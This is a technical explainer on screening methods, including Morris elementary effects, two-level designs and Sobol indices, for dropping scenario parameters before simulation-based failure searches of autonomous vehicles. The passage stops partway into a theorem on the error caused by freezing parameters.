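# Dropping scenario parameters by sensitivity screening before searching for failures of autonomous systems

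## Searching for failures and leaving parameters out

Engineers who build self-driving cars, robotic submarines and other autonomous systems do much of their testing in simulation, because real trials are expensive and can be dangerous. A tester can vary many quantities in a simulation, such as the speed of the current, the position of an obstacle or the hour at which a mission starts. Often there are too many to search every combination for failures. A common remedy is sensitivity screening, in which the tester runs a small preliminary study to rank the quantities by their influence on the system's performance, drops those with little influence, and searches for failures among the rest. Screening can greatly reduce the computation needed, but the search may miss failures that depend on a dropped quantity.

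### Scenarios, scores and failure regions

A scenario parameter, or dimension, is one quantity that the tester can vary. With d parameters, each with a minimum and maximum value, a scenario is a point x = (x₁, …, x_d) in a d-dimensional box X. The simulation runs the scenario and returns a performance score g(x), such as the smallest distance between the vehicle and any obstacle. The tester sets a requirement θ, and the system fails when the score is below θ. The failure set is F = {x in X : g(x) < θ}, and the failure indicator I(x) is 1 on F and 0 elsewhere. F may have several connected pieces, each of which is called a failure region.

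Testers want different things from F. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three tasks: finding a scenario that fails (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A completeness claim, that a search has found every failure region in the box or every one above a stated size, requires more than any of these tasks. Falsification does little to support such a claim because its methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave other possible failures unexplored (*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, 2024).

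The parameter space being searched is already a simplification of the world. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), de Gelder and Op den Camp took manoeuvres recorded on German motorways and simulated each one twice, once with the recorded motion and once with the motion reduced to a few parameters. One of their descriptions of a car cutting in kept only two speeds and treated the lane change as instantaneous. The choice of parameters had a significant influence on which scenarios ended in failure. A claim of completeness therefore applies only within the chosen parameter space, which leaves out some details before any screening starts.

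### Mapping the boundary

Adaptive boundary mapping looks for the border of F by using earlier results to choose new simulations, so that runs concentrate along it. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, developed a version for a naval test-planning tool called RAPT and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to follow waypoints, hold position in three survey areas, reach a transmission area within a time window and return home, all while avoiding obstacles and a no-go region. The search begins with a batch of scenarios scattered over the whole box. It uses their scores to build a statistical model that is quick to evaluate, picks the next batch with the model, simulates that batch, and repeats. Mullins rates a candidate scenario by multiplying how much the scores of its nearest neighbours vary by how far away those neighbours are.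 Runs therefore concentrate where a small change of scenario changes the result and where earlier runs are sparse. In one pair of nearly identical layouts on opposite sides of the border, the vehicle got round a barrier in one but not in the other.

Following a border that the search has already touched is easier than finding a separate one. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, also frame the problem with a box, a score and a threshold. They fit a classifier to the pass/fail labels, since the score itself may jump at the border, and then explore along the estimated border to spread new runs evenly over it. Their method refines a connected piece that the initial scatter of runs has already hit, but they say it is "not obvious why it would 'discover' another connected component".

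So the search has to find separate failure regions in the initial scatter, or in later exploration away from known borders. Corso and colleagues measure the gaps in a scatter by its dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the box that contains no sampled scenario. If that radius is r, any failure region large enough to hold a ball of radius greater than r must contain at least one of the runs. This guarantees completeness for regions of that size, but making r small takes very many runs when d is large.

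### Why the number of parameters matters

A tester who tries ten levels of each of five parameters has 10⁵ scenarios to run, which takes about 28 hours at one second per run. With eighteen parameters there are 10¹⁸ scenarios, and the same computer would need about 32 billion years.

Eighteen is the number in the underwater mission. Mullins varied:

- the start time, which sets the tidal current
- the opening time and the length of the transmission window
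- the latitude and longitude of the transmission area, the no-go region, three minor obstacles and two barriers (fourteen parameters)
- the order of priority of the three survey areas

The order of priority has only six possible values, so the exact grid is a little smaller, at 6 × 10¹⁷. Mullins had a computing cluster and submitted a million runs for each search method. A million runs spread evenly over 18 dimensions cover barely more than two levels per parameter.

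Adaptive mapping reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the border itself has d − 1 dimensions. Betti and colleagues tested how their method scales from two to six dimensions and warn that its overhead may become too large in very high-dimensional spaces. According to *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* (2021), structural assumptions about the function are the only way to avoid an exponential dependence on dimension when modelling it.

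If a failure region covers a fifth of the range of each of five parameters, it fills 0.2⁵ of the parameter space, about one part in 3,000, and a few thousand random runs will probably hit it. With 18 parameters, the region fills 0.2¹⁸, or about one part in four trillion. But if the failure depends on only two of the 18 parameters and occurs whatever the other 16 do, the region fills 4 percent of the space and random runs will easily hit it. The failures that become hard to find as parameters are added are those that need many parameters to take particular values at once. Screening relies on there being no such failures, or at least on the tester keeping the parameters they need.

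### Screening and its vocabulary

Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, define screening as discovering which inputs have a substantive effect on the output. Screening relies on factor sparsity, the principle that only a small proportion of the inputs matter much. They describe this principle as widely observed, but add that a small screening experiment may not reliably detect the important inputs when the principle does not hold.

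If each parameter has a low and a high setting, a parameter's main effect is the average score over all scenarios where it is high, minus the average over all scenarios where it is low. Parameters interact when the effect of one depends on the values of others. For two parameters, Woods and Lewis measure the interaction as half the difference between the first parameter's effect when the second is high and its effect when the second is low.

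An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. An obstacle sits either north or south of a channel, and the tide either ebbs or floods. The scores are:

| | Ebb tide | Flood tide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle north | 2 | 10 |
| Obstacle south | 10 | 2 |

The average score is 6 whether the obstacle is north or south, so the obstacle's main effect is zero, as is the tide's. Yet moving the obstacle from north to south raises the score by 8 on the ebb and lowers it by 8 on the flood, the largest interaction possible with these scores. If the requirement is a score of 5, moving the obstacle changes the verdict on either tide. Screening on main effects alone assumes that important interactions involve only parameters with large main effects. Woods and Lewis cite evidence, mostly from industrial experiments, that this assumption can fail, and note that a screening study may then overlook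 important parameters.

Strictly, an inert parameter never changes the result anywhere in the box. Statisticians often use the word more loosely. For example, *Optimal Designs for Two-Stage Inference* (2023) counts an effect as inert when its size is at or below a chosen positive threshold. *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* observes that most inputs have some influence, however slight. In practice, screening therefore usually has to use the loose sense, which makes the number of parameters to keep somewhat arbitrary.

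### What to do with a weak parameter

**Freezing** a dropped parameter means holding it at one value during the later search. Spagnol, Le Riche and Da Veiga (2018), in *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection*, describe this as a common habit among engineers, who find the parameters that drive most of the variation, fix the others, and optimise over what remains. In a worked example in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), screening shows that three inputs affect neither output, and the analysts fix each at its most probable value. The reduced space is the set of scenarios that remain after freezing.

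Much of this practice comes from optimisation, where one good design is enough. The search can therefore copy the values of the weak parameters from the best point so far. *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimization using Lasso Variable Selection* (2025) reviews this option and warns that it can trap the search in a local optimum. If the goal is to find every failure region, a search trapped in this way will miss at least one.

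The second option is **random variation**, in which the tester no longer controls the weak parameters but lets their values change from run to run. Iooss and Marrel (2017), in *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments*, did this for a nuclear reactor code that simulates a loss-of-coolant accident. Their tests identified seven of the code's 27 uncertain inputs as significant. Their method treats the other 20 as a single random input and fits a second model to the scatter it causes. They retain this scatter because it matters for the robustness of later safety studies.

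For boundary mapping, though, random variation in the unsteered parameters means the system can pass one run and fail another at the same setting of the steered parameters. If the system fails at only 1 percent of the values that the unsteered parameters can take at that setting, a run there has a 1 percent chance of revealing the failure. Betti and colleagues assume a deterministic simulation and leave noisy ones for future work.

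Mullins keeps every parameter but gives the weak ones less weight, a method called sensitivity scaling. The method estimates each parameter's importance from the runs so far and multiplies the parameter's range by that importance before measuring distances between scenarios. Two scenarios that differ only in a weak parameter then count as near-duplicates, so the search is unlikely to run both. Candidate scenarios can still take values across the full range of every parameter, but coverage along the weak parameters is thin and largely a matter of chance. Mullins thought that removing non-contributing parameters might improve the search further, which would amount to freezing them.

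### What a map of the reduced space covers

Freezing leaves a gap between the search and the claim that one can state exactly. Write each scenario as x = (u, v), where u holds the parameters the tester keeps and v the ones the tester drops, and let v₀ be the frozen values. A search of the reduced space, even a perfect one, establishes I(u, v₀) for every u. The map covers the full box only if

I(u, v) = I(u, v₀) for every u and every v.

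The equality requires that the dropped parameters never change whether a scenario counts as a failure. The full failure set is then the mapped set extended unchanged along the dropped dimensions. If the equality does not hold, the map misclassifies at least one scenario in the box.

The equality does not hold in the tide example. If the obstacle is fixed to the north, a search over the tide produces a map that correctly shows failure on the ebb and success on the flood. Both results are wrong when the obstacle is to the south. More searching over the tide would not reveal this, because the obstacle stays fixed.

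The equality concerns the verdict, not the score, and a parameter can affect one much more than the other. If the requirement is to stay 5 metres clear of obstacles, a parameter that moves the closest approach from 80 metres to 40 has a large effect on the score but does not change the verdict. A parameter that moves it from 5.1 metres to 4.9 hardly affects the score but turns a pass into a failure. Spagnol and colleagues similarly argue that, in optimisation, the usual influence measures suit regression but do not identify the inputs that most lead to good or permissible solutions.

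A tester who needs only one failing scenario from each failure region, rather than a full map, can fix v at v₀ if every region crosses the slice v = v₀. This condition is weaker than what a full map requires, but it must still hold for every region in the box, including those nobody has seen. A low rank in a screening study typically describes an average over sampled scenarios, so drawing a conclusion about all scenarios takes further argument, for instance from the known structure of the system.

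### Estimating a probability instead

A tester who only wants to know how often the system fails does not face this trouble in the same form. The tester can give the parameters a probability distribution, draw n scenarios independently from it, and use the share that fail as an estimate of the failure probability p. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) gives the relative error of this estimate as √((1 − p)/(np)), which does not depend on the number of parameters. For p = 10⁻⁷ and a relative error of 10 percent, the tester needs about 10⁹ runs, whether there are five parameters or five hundred. The formula is exact for independent runs, so the estimate takes this many runs because failures are rare. The paper adds that plain sampling does become less efficient in high dimension, in ways the relative error does not capture.

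Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to give a bound that also doesn't depend on d. After N runs without a failure, the probability that p is as large as p₀ is at most 2exp(−2Np₀²). The bound is loose, and for p₀ = 0.01 it requires about 18,400 clean runs to reach 95 percent confidence. A direct calculation requires far fewer. If p were 0.01 or more, the chance of N clean runs would be at most 0.99ᴺ, which drops below 5 percent at N = 299.

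A tester who only wants to estimate the overall failure probability p therefore has no statistical reason to drop parameters, because drawing all 18 at random takes no more runs than drawing five. But the estimate gives no assurance about individual failure regions. Suppose p is 1 percent, so that 10,000 runs estimate it to within about 10 percent of its value, and one separate failure region has a probability of one in a million. There is a 99 percent chance that none of the runs lands in that region, and missing it makes the estimate of p no less accurate.

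## Morris elementary effects and other screening designs

The simplest screening study starts from one baseline scenario and changes each of the d parameters once, which takes d + 1 runs. Every comparison leaves the other parameters at their baseline values, so the study can miss interactions. In a simulated game of capture the flag from the lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation*, changing speed and stealth one at a time suggests that neither matters, although the two interact. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, Morris (1991) kept the one-at-a-time changes but repeated them from several random starting points. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to assess industrial simulations, calls Morris's method the most widely used for screening.

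### Trajectories on a grid

The tester first rescales every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and allows it only p equally spaced values: 0, 1/(p − 1), 2/(p − 1), …, 1. The usual choice is an even p and a step of

Δ = p / [2(p − 1)].

With p = 4, the allowed values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the step is 2/3. Each value is one step away from exactly one other value (0 from 2/3, and 1/3 from 1), so the design samples all four values equally often on average.

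The runs follow random trajectories through this grid:

1. Pick a grid point at random and simulate that scenario.
2. Pick a parameter at random, move it by Δ in whichever direction stays in range, and simulate the new scenario.
3. From there, move another parameter in the same way, and continue until every parameter has moved once.
4. Start again from a new random grid point, until there are r trajectories.

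Two successive runs differ in one parameter only. They give one elementary effect for that parameter, which is the change in the score divided by the step:

EEᵢ(x) = [g(x + Δeᵢ) − g(x)] / Δ,

where adding Δeᵢ moves parameter i and nothing else. For a downward move the divisor is −Δ, so a positive effect always means that the score rises with the parameter.

A trajectory takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each of the d parameters, so a study with r trajectories takes r(d + 1) runs. For the 18 parameters of the underwater mission and r = 10, that is 190 runs, or just over three minutes at one second per run. The full four-level grid has 4¹⁸ scenarios, about 69 billion. *One-at-a-Time Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (Sun, Santner and Dean, 2013) reports that Morris used only four trajectories on a test function with 20 parameters. *An effective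 screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) gives 10 to 50 as the typical range for r.

### Mean, absolute mean and spread

The tester now has r elementary effects for each parameter. Morris summarised them by their mean and standard deviation:

μᵢ = (1/r) Σ EEᵢ

σᵢ = √[ Σ (EEᵢ − μᵢ)² / (r − 1) ]

The mean has a flaw. If raising a parameter helps in some scenarios and hurts in others, positive and negative effects cancel, and μ can be near zero for an important parameter. Campolongo and colleagues therefore average the absolute values instead:

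μ*ᵢ = (1/r) Σ |EEᵢ|

Taking absolute values to compute μ* loses the direction of the effect, but the tester can compute μ from the same runs. If μ is near zero and μ* is high, the parameter's effects have different signs in different parts of the parameter space.

### A worked example

The invented tide example from the previous section extends easily to a grid. Let x₁ be the obstacle's position from north (0) to south (1), x₂ the tide from ebb (0) to flood (1), and x₃ the water depth from shallow (0) to deep (1). The score is

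g = 6 − 16(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + 3x₃.

In shallow water this reproduces the four scores of the earlier table, and depth adds up to 3. One trajectory with p = 4 might run as follows:

| Run | Obstacle | Tide | Depth | Score | Elementary effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 3.00 | |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 8.33 | Obstacle: 5.33 ÷ 2/3 = 8 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 10.33 | Depth: 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3 |
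| 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 8.56 | Tide: −1.78 ÷ 2/3 = −2.67 |

Three more trajectories could complete the set like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | μ | μ* | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle | 8 | −8 | 2.67 | −2.67 | 0 | 5.33 | 6.89 |
| Tide | −2.67 | 2.67 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 5.33 | 6.89 |
| Depth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A tester who ranks the parameters by μ keeps the depth and drops the obstacle and the tide, even though those two rank highest by μ*.

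The table's μ and μ* happen to equal the averages over the whole grid, but four random trajectories will often be less balanced. The size of the obstacle's effect is only 2.67 if the tide is at 1/3 or 2/3 when the obstacle moves, which happens half the time. With probability 1/16, this happens in all four trajectories. The obstacle's μ* is then 2.67, so it wrongly ranks below the depth, whose μ* is 3. With ten trajectories, the probability of this error falls to about one in a thousand.

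### Reading the plot

Analysts usually plot each parameter as a point, with μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical. Parameters near the origin had little effect wherever the trajectories tested them, so they are the candidates for dropping. A parameter far to the right and low on the plot, like the depth at (3, 0), has nearly the same effect everywhere. A parameter high on the plot, like the obstacle or the tide, both at (5.33, 6.89), has an effect that varies across the parameter space.

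The tester cannot tell from the plot whether the effect changes because the score responds nonlinearly to the parameter or because the parameter interacts with others. Sun and colleagues distinguish the two by plotting the elementary effects of one parameter against the values of another. In a test with six inputs, the effects of one input clearly depended on the value of the input it interacted with.

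σ is also useful for a parameter that matters only rarely. Suppose that one of its r elementary effects has size E and the rest are zero. Then μ* = E/r and σ = E/√r, which for r = 10 gives 0.1E and 0.32E. The parameter therefore stands out more in σ than in μ*, and a tester who looks only at μ* is more likely to drop it. If none of the r steps lands where the parameter matters, both statistics are zero. How likely that is depends on the size of the region where it matters.

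Sources disagree about how reliable the resulting ranking is. Campolongo and colleagues consider μ* sufficient on its own for a reliable ranking. Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2022) say that screening indicators are qualitative and cannot be used for ranking at all.

Campolongo and colleagues also tried the method on a model of sulphur chemistry in the atmosphere with 56 uncertain inputs. Ten trajectories on a four-level grid took 570 runs of one to five minutes each. A separate variance analysis then showed that the 14 least influential inputs together accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance in each of the model's five outputs. This is good evidence that μ* identifies inputs with little influence on average, but the model had no pass/fail requirement, so the test could not show whether any of the 14 could turn a success into a failure.

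### What the grid never tries

With p = 4, each parameter takes only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose the vehicle fails whenever the obstacle's position is between 0.35 and 0.65 of its range, whatever the other parameters are, and that the position has no effect outside that interval. This failure region fills 30 percent of the box but contains no grid point. Every elementary effect of the position is therefore zero, and so are μ, μ* and σ, however many trajectories the tester runs. If the tester instead used the 190 runs for independent random scenarios, the chance of missing the region would be 0.7¹⁹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁰.

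The example works only if the failure is abrupt. If the score declined gradually as the obstacle neared the middle, the runs at 1/3 and 2/3 would show the decline.

The fixed step causes a separate problem because no elementary effect compares 0 with 1/3, or 1/3 with 2/3. For example, a score that varies as cos(3πx) equals 1 at 0 and 2/3, and −1 at 1/3 and 1. Every elementary effect is zero, even though the score changes over its full range between neighbouring grid values.

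Parameters with a few distinct options need care for the same reasons. The underwater mission can prioritize its survey areas in six orders, and a four-level grid would leave out two of them. A six-level grid (p = 6) can include all six, but its step is three levels long, so the method compares each order with only one of the other five.

A finer grid has narrower gaps between values, but each trajectory uses only two values of each parameter. Ten trajectories therefore try at most 20 values per parameter, however fine the grid is.

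### Later sampling schemes

Random trajectories can bunch together and leave much of the grid unvisited. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and simulate only the ten or so that lie farthest apart. This covers the grid more evenly with the same number of simulations, but the grid still has only four values per parameter.

Sun and colleagues replace the grid with a sample of starting points spread evenly over the space. Each trajectory starts from one of these points and moves each parameter a random distance towards the farther end of its range. From 0.3, for example, a parameter moves up by between 0.35 and 0.7. They designed the scheme for spaces where some combinations of values are impossible, but it also works when every combination is possible. Each trajectory leaves gaps between the values it tries, but the gaps differ between trajectories, so adding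 more trajectories gradually fills them.

In a radial design, the tester changes one parameter from a random starting point, returns to that point, changes the next parameter, and so on. Each group of d + 1 runs still gives one elementary effect per parameter. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* builds on earlier work that found this design superior for computing the total index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given parameter alone or through interactions. The same runs can therefore be used for screening and for a later variance analysis. *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties* (Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni, 2009) also presents a screening design whose runs give accurate variance-based measures if there are enough of them.

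The number of trajectories is another choice that the tester can leave open. Henze, Rußer and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Sampling Strategy for Morris' Method of Elementary Effects*, developed a stopping rule with automated driving in mind, where the inputs include the position, speed and heading of every other vehicle. After M elementary effects for parameter i, they measure how much its μ* has moved over the last ten:

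εᵢ² = (1/10) Σ (μ*ᵢ,M₋ₗ − μ*ᵢ,M)² / (μ*ᵢ,M)², summed over l = 1, …, 10.

They stop sampling a parameter when this number falls below one threshold, and end the study when its average over all parameters falls below another. In a test with six parameters, the total number of samples ranged from 60 with the loosest threshold to 4,012 with the strictest. Stopping each parameter separately saved at most 18 percent compared with sampling every parameter as often as the one that needed the most samples. Henze and colleagues recommend at least 30 samples per parameter and warn that taking too few makes it easy to overlook influential parameters. With 18 parameters, that minimum requires 30 trajectories, or 570 runs.

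A stable μ* can still be inaccurate. If a parameter matters in only a small part of the box, its early effects may all be small and similar, and the rule may stop sampling it before any step reaches that part. Barbedienne and colleagues describe a variant by Sohier and colleagues that instead adds samples for the parameters whose estimated influence is low. This suits a failure search better, because wrongly dropping a parameter affects every later stage of the analysis.

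### Two-level designs

Morris's method assumes little about how the score depends on the parameters. In a tutorial in *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (Hanson and Hemez, 2005), Morris explains that a tester who can assume more needs fewer runs. Designs that try only a low and a high value of each parameter, and change many parameters at once, need far fewer runs because they assume more. Sanchez (2005), in *Work Smarter, Not Harder*, recommends designed experiments for simulation because they let an analyst examine many more factors than trial and error would.

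| Design | Runs for 18 parameters | Values tried per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full two-level factorial | 262,144 | 2 |
| Morris, ten trajectories, p = 4 | 190 | 4 |
| Definitive screening design | 37 | 3 |
| Regular fractional factorial for main effects | 32 | 2 |
| Plackett–Burman | 20 | 2 |
| Supersaturated | 18 or fewer | 2 |
| Sequential bifurcation, one influential parameter | 7 or fewer | 2 |

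**Fractional factorials.** A full factorial runs every combination of low and high values, and a fractional factorial runs a carefully chosen part of them. The saving has a price called aliasing, which means that some effects share a single estimate and the tester cannot separate them. In the tide example, four runs can cover three parameters if the water is deep exactly when the obstacle and the tide are both low or both high:

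| Obstacle | Tide | Depth | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | Ebb | Deep | 5 |
| South | Ebb | Shallow | 10 |
| North | Flood | Shallow | 10 |
| South | Flood | Deep | 5 |

The average score is 7.5 for either position of the obstacle and for either tide, so neither seems to have an effect. Depth seems to lower the score by 5, but it actually raises the score by 3. The estimate is the sum of depth's true effect, 3, and the interaction between obstacle and tide, −8. A tester would keep depth and drop the two parameters that cause most of the variation. If depth raised the score by 8 instead of 3, all four runs would return 10 and all three parameters would seem to have no effect.

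Larger fractions reduce the confusion. Woods and Lewis classify the designs by resolution:

- In resolution III, at least one main effect shares an estimate with a two-parameter interaction.
- In resolution IV, main effects are free of two-parameter interactions, but some of these interactions share estimates with each other.
- In resolution V, main effects and two-parameter interactions are all free of one another, but the design usually takes too many runs for screening.

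A resolution IV design would estimate the depth's effect correctly, but it would still put the main effects of the obstacle and the tide at zero, because they are zero. A tester who drops parameters by their main effects therefore relies on the previous section's assumption about interactions, which statisticians call strong effect heredity. That assumption is false if a failure requires a particular combination of two parameters, neither of which changes the average score.

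Two-level designs also miss anything that happens only in the middle of a range. A definitive screening design, which Woods and Lewis also cover, adds a middle value so that the tester can estimate curvature. It also pairs each run with its mirror image so that two-parameter interactions don't bias the main-effect estimates. The design can still miss a failure that occurs only between the three values.

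**Plackett–Burman designs.** The number of runs in a regular fraction must be a power of two, while Plackett–Burman designs also exist for other multiples of four, such as 12 and 20. Twelve runs are enough to estimate 11 main effects if interactions are negligible. Azzini and colleagues state a stricter assumption, that the score is additive (without interactions) and monotonic (always rising or always falling with each parameter).

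In the 12-run design, each two-parameter interaction shifts the estimated main effects of the nine parameters outside it up or down by a third of its size, but does not change the estimates for the two parameters in it. If the obstacle and the tide were among 11 parameters, their interaction of size 8 would shift each of the other nine estimates by about 2.7 and leave their own at zero. The tester might then keep several harmless parameters and drop the two that can cause the failure.

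**Supersaturated designs** have too few runs to estimate all the main effects separately. With 18 parameters and 12 runs, the tester has 12 equations for 19 unknowns (18 main effects and an overall average), so many sets of effects can fit the results exactly. The analysis usually picks a set with few large effects, so it depends on factor sparsity. Analysts have used these designs with models of electronic circuits, extraterrestrial atmospheres and maritime terrorism. Woods and Lewis note that the designs have been controversial, and cite evidence that they work when few parameters matter and those few have large effects.

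This assumption does not hold when a failure builds up from many moderate contributions. For example, a vehicle may miss its time window only when a slightly stronger current, a slightly longer route and several small detours occur together. No single effect is large, and the analysis may attribute the delay to one or two parameters that happened to change in step with the others. An influential parameter's estimate can also shrink to zero when the other effects mixed into it have the opposite sign.

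Group screening tests parameters in groups, just as medical laboratories once pooled blood samples so that a single test could clear many people. The tester moves all the parameters in a group from low to high together, drops the groups that have no effect, and examines the members of the remaining groups individually.

Opposite effects within a group can cancel. If a stronger current reduces the clearance by 5 metres and a shift in the transmission area increases it by 5, a group containing only these two parameters appears to have no effect, and the tester drops both. The classical method therefore assumes that all influential parameters change the score in the same direction, which the tester arranges by choosing which end of each range to call high. Interactions can also make a group appear to have no effect. With the obstacle and the tide in one group, the score is 2 when both are low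 and 2 when both are high.

Campolongo and colleagues adapted the Morris method to groups by moving each group's members in random directions and averaging the absolute changes. Two parameters with opposing effects then cancel when they move in the same direction but reinforce each other when they move in opposite directions. With 18 parameters in six groups, ten trajectories take 70 runs, but the tester does not learn which parameters within a group matter.

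**Sequential bifurcation** applies group screening repeatedly. The tester runs one scenario with every parameter low and one with every parameter high. If the scores differ, the tester splits the parameters into two groups and makes one more run, with one group high and the other low, to see which group accounts for the difference. The tester keeps splitting groups this way, with one run per split, until single parameters remain. Seven runs are enough to find one influential parameter among 18.

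The method needs a score close to a weighted sum of the parameters, and the sign of every weight must be known. Barbedienne and colleagues say this limits its use for simulation models that suppliers deliver in compiled form. Testers of autonomous vehicles often cannot know the signs either, since a stronger current may carry the vehicle away from one obstacle and towards another.

The procedure can go wrong after only two runs, as the tide example shows even without the depth parameter. If the tester treats flood as the low setting of the tide and ebb as the high one, the run with both parameters low has the obstacle in the north on a flood tide, and the run with both high has it in the south on an ebb tide. Both runs score 10 and pass. Because the scores are equal, the tester stops and drops both parameters, although the other two combinations, north with ebb and south with flood, score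 2 and fail.

Woods and Lewis describe a version that adds the mirror image of each run, swapping high and low values, so that two-parameter interactions no longer bias the estimated group effects. This version still requires strong effect heredity. In the tide example it also stops after two runs, because the all-low and all-high scenarios are already mirror images.

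## Sobol indices and the error made by freezing a parameter

Sobol indices let a tester estimate the error caused by freezing parameters, whereas the designs in the previous section only help choose which ones to freeze. The indices divide the variance of the performance score among the parameters and their interactions, and a theorem published in 2007 converts the frozen parameters' share of the variance into an average error. Computing the indices takes far more runs than the Morris method.

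### Splitting the variance

Suppose the tester draws every parameter independently and uniformly from its range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score then varies from run to run, with mean g₀ and variance D. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, writes the score as a sum of 2ᵈ terms, one for each possible set of parameters:

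g(x) = g₀ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + g₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d).

The term gᵢ(xᵢ) is the score averaged over all the other parameters with parameter i held at xᵢ, minus g₀. The term gᵢⱼ is the score averaged over the rest with both i and j held fixed, minus g₀, gᵢ and gⱼ, which leaves only what the pair adds jointly. Terms for larger sets are defined the same way.

Every term except g₀ averages to zero over any one of its own parameters. The product of two different terms therefore averages to zero as well, because some parameter appears in one of them and not in the other, and averaging over that parameter first gives zero. This step relies on independence. Squaring g − g₀ and averaging then leaves no cross terms, so the variances of the terms add up:

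D = Σ Dᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ + … + D₁₂…d.

The first-order index of parameter i, Sᵢ = Dᵢ/D, is the share of the variance due to i alone. The total index Tᵢ is the share due to all terms that involve i, alone or with other parameters. It also equals the average variance that remains when every parameter except i is held fixed, divided by D.

The invented tide score from the previous section was g = 6 − 16(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) + 3x₃, and it has only two terms besides its mean of 7.5:

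| Term | Formula | Variance | Share of D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth alone | 3(x₃ − ½) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Obstacle and tide together | −16(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) | 1.78 | 0.70 |

The obstacle and the tide each have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.70. The depth has a value of 0.30 for both indices. The three total indices add up to 1.70 because the totals for the obstacle and the tide both include the interaction between them.

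First-order indices miss interactions just as main effects do, so the total index is the one to use for screening. The difference can be large in bigger problems too. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) uses a test function with 1,000 parameters in which the first-order indices together account for only 35 percent of the variance, and interactions account for the rest.

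Plischke and Borgonovo note in *What about totals?* that a parameter's total index is exactly zero if and only if the output does not depend on that parameter. The output can still differ on a set of inputs with zero volume, such as at a single value of a continuous parameter.

### Estimating the indices

If one draws two values independently from the same distribution, the average squared difference between them is twice the variance. This gives a simple recipe for the total index. Run a random scenario x, redraw parameter i and nothing else to get x′, run that too, and average over many such pairs:

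Tᵢ = E[(g(x) − g(x′))²] / (2D).

Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe the usual way to organise the runs:

1. Draw two random tables, A and B, each with N rows (scenarios) and d columns (parameters).
2. For each parameter i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B.
3. Simulate every row of A, of B and of the d copies.

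This takes N(d + 2) runs. With d = 18 and N = 1,000, that is 20,000 runs, or about five and a half hours at one second each. Ten Morris trajectories take about three minutes. The formula above compares A only with the copies, so a tester who wants just the total indices can skip the 1,000 runs of B. Each row of A, together with its d altered versions, forms one group of the radial design described earlier.

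Other formulas can estimate the total index from much the same runs, but they differ in accuracy. Puy and colleagues compared eight of them while randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of runs (10 to 1,000) and the input distributions. The squared-difference formula, which they attribute to Jansen, was among the most accurate both for ranking inputs and for estimating the true index values.

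One reason small indices are hard to estimate is that some formulas multiply scores together and then subtract the square of the mean, which can leave a small difference between two large numbers. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) describes an experiment on a function with a mean of 27, where the variance due to one parameter was 0.0675. The original formula computes that variance as the difference between two numbers near 729, and with 256,000 samples its answer was 2.2 times too large. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) also reports that the standard pick-freeze estimator, which keeps some parameter values and redraws the rest, estimates large indices well and small ones poorly. The squared-difference formula avoids the subtraction. Owen points out that it averages small squares when the index is small and returns exactly zero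 when the parameter has no effect.

The second reason also affects the squared-difference formula. Suppose redrawing a parameter changes the score in only one pair in 1,000, but by a large amount. With N = 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that no pair shows a change. The estimate is then zero, and the tester cannot tell from the data that it is wrong. Estimating the index to within about 10 percent would take N = 100,000, or two million runs for 18 parameters.

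Some methods need fewer runs, but they help less with this problem. In a test reported in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025), an emulator (a statistical model fitted to the runs) needed 1,000 runs to match the accuracy that FAST, an older method based on Fourier analysis, reached with two million. FAST with 1,000 runs was unreliable, especially for total indices. But an emulator interpolates between runs, so it cannot reveal an abrupt effect in a part of the box where there were no runs. Portone and colleagues estimate indices from ordinary random runs, whose number does not depend on d. They estimate only first-order indices because estimating total indices from such data takes far more samples.

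### The freezing theorem

As before, let u be the parameters the tester keeps, v the ones the tester drops, and v₀ the frozen values. The scaled squared error of the reduced simulation is

δ(v₀) = E[(g(u, v) − g(u, v₀))²] / D,

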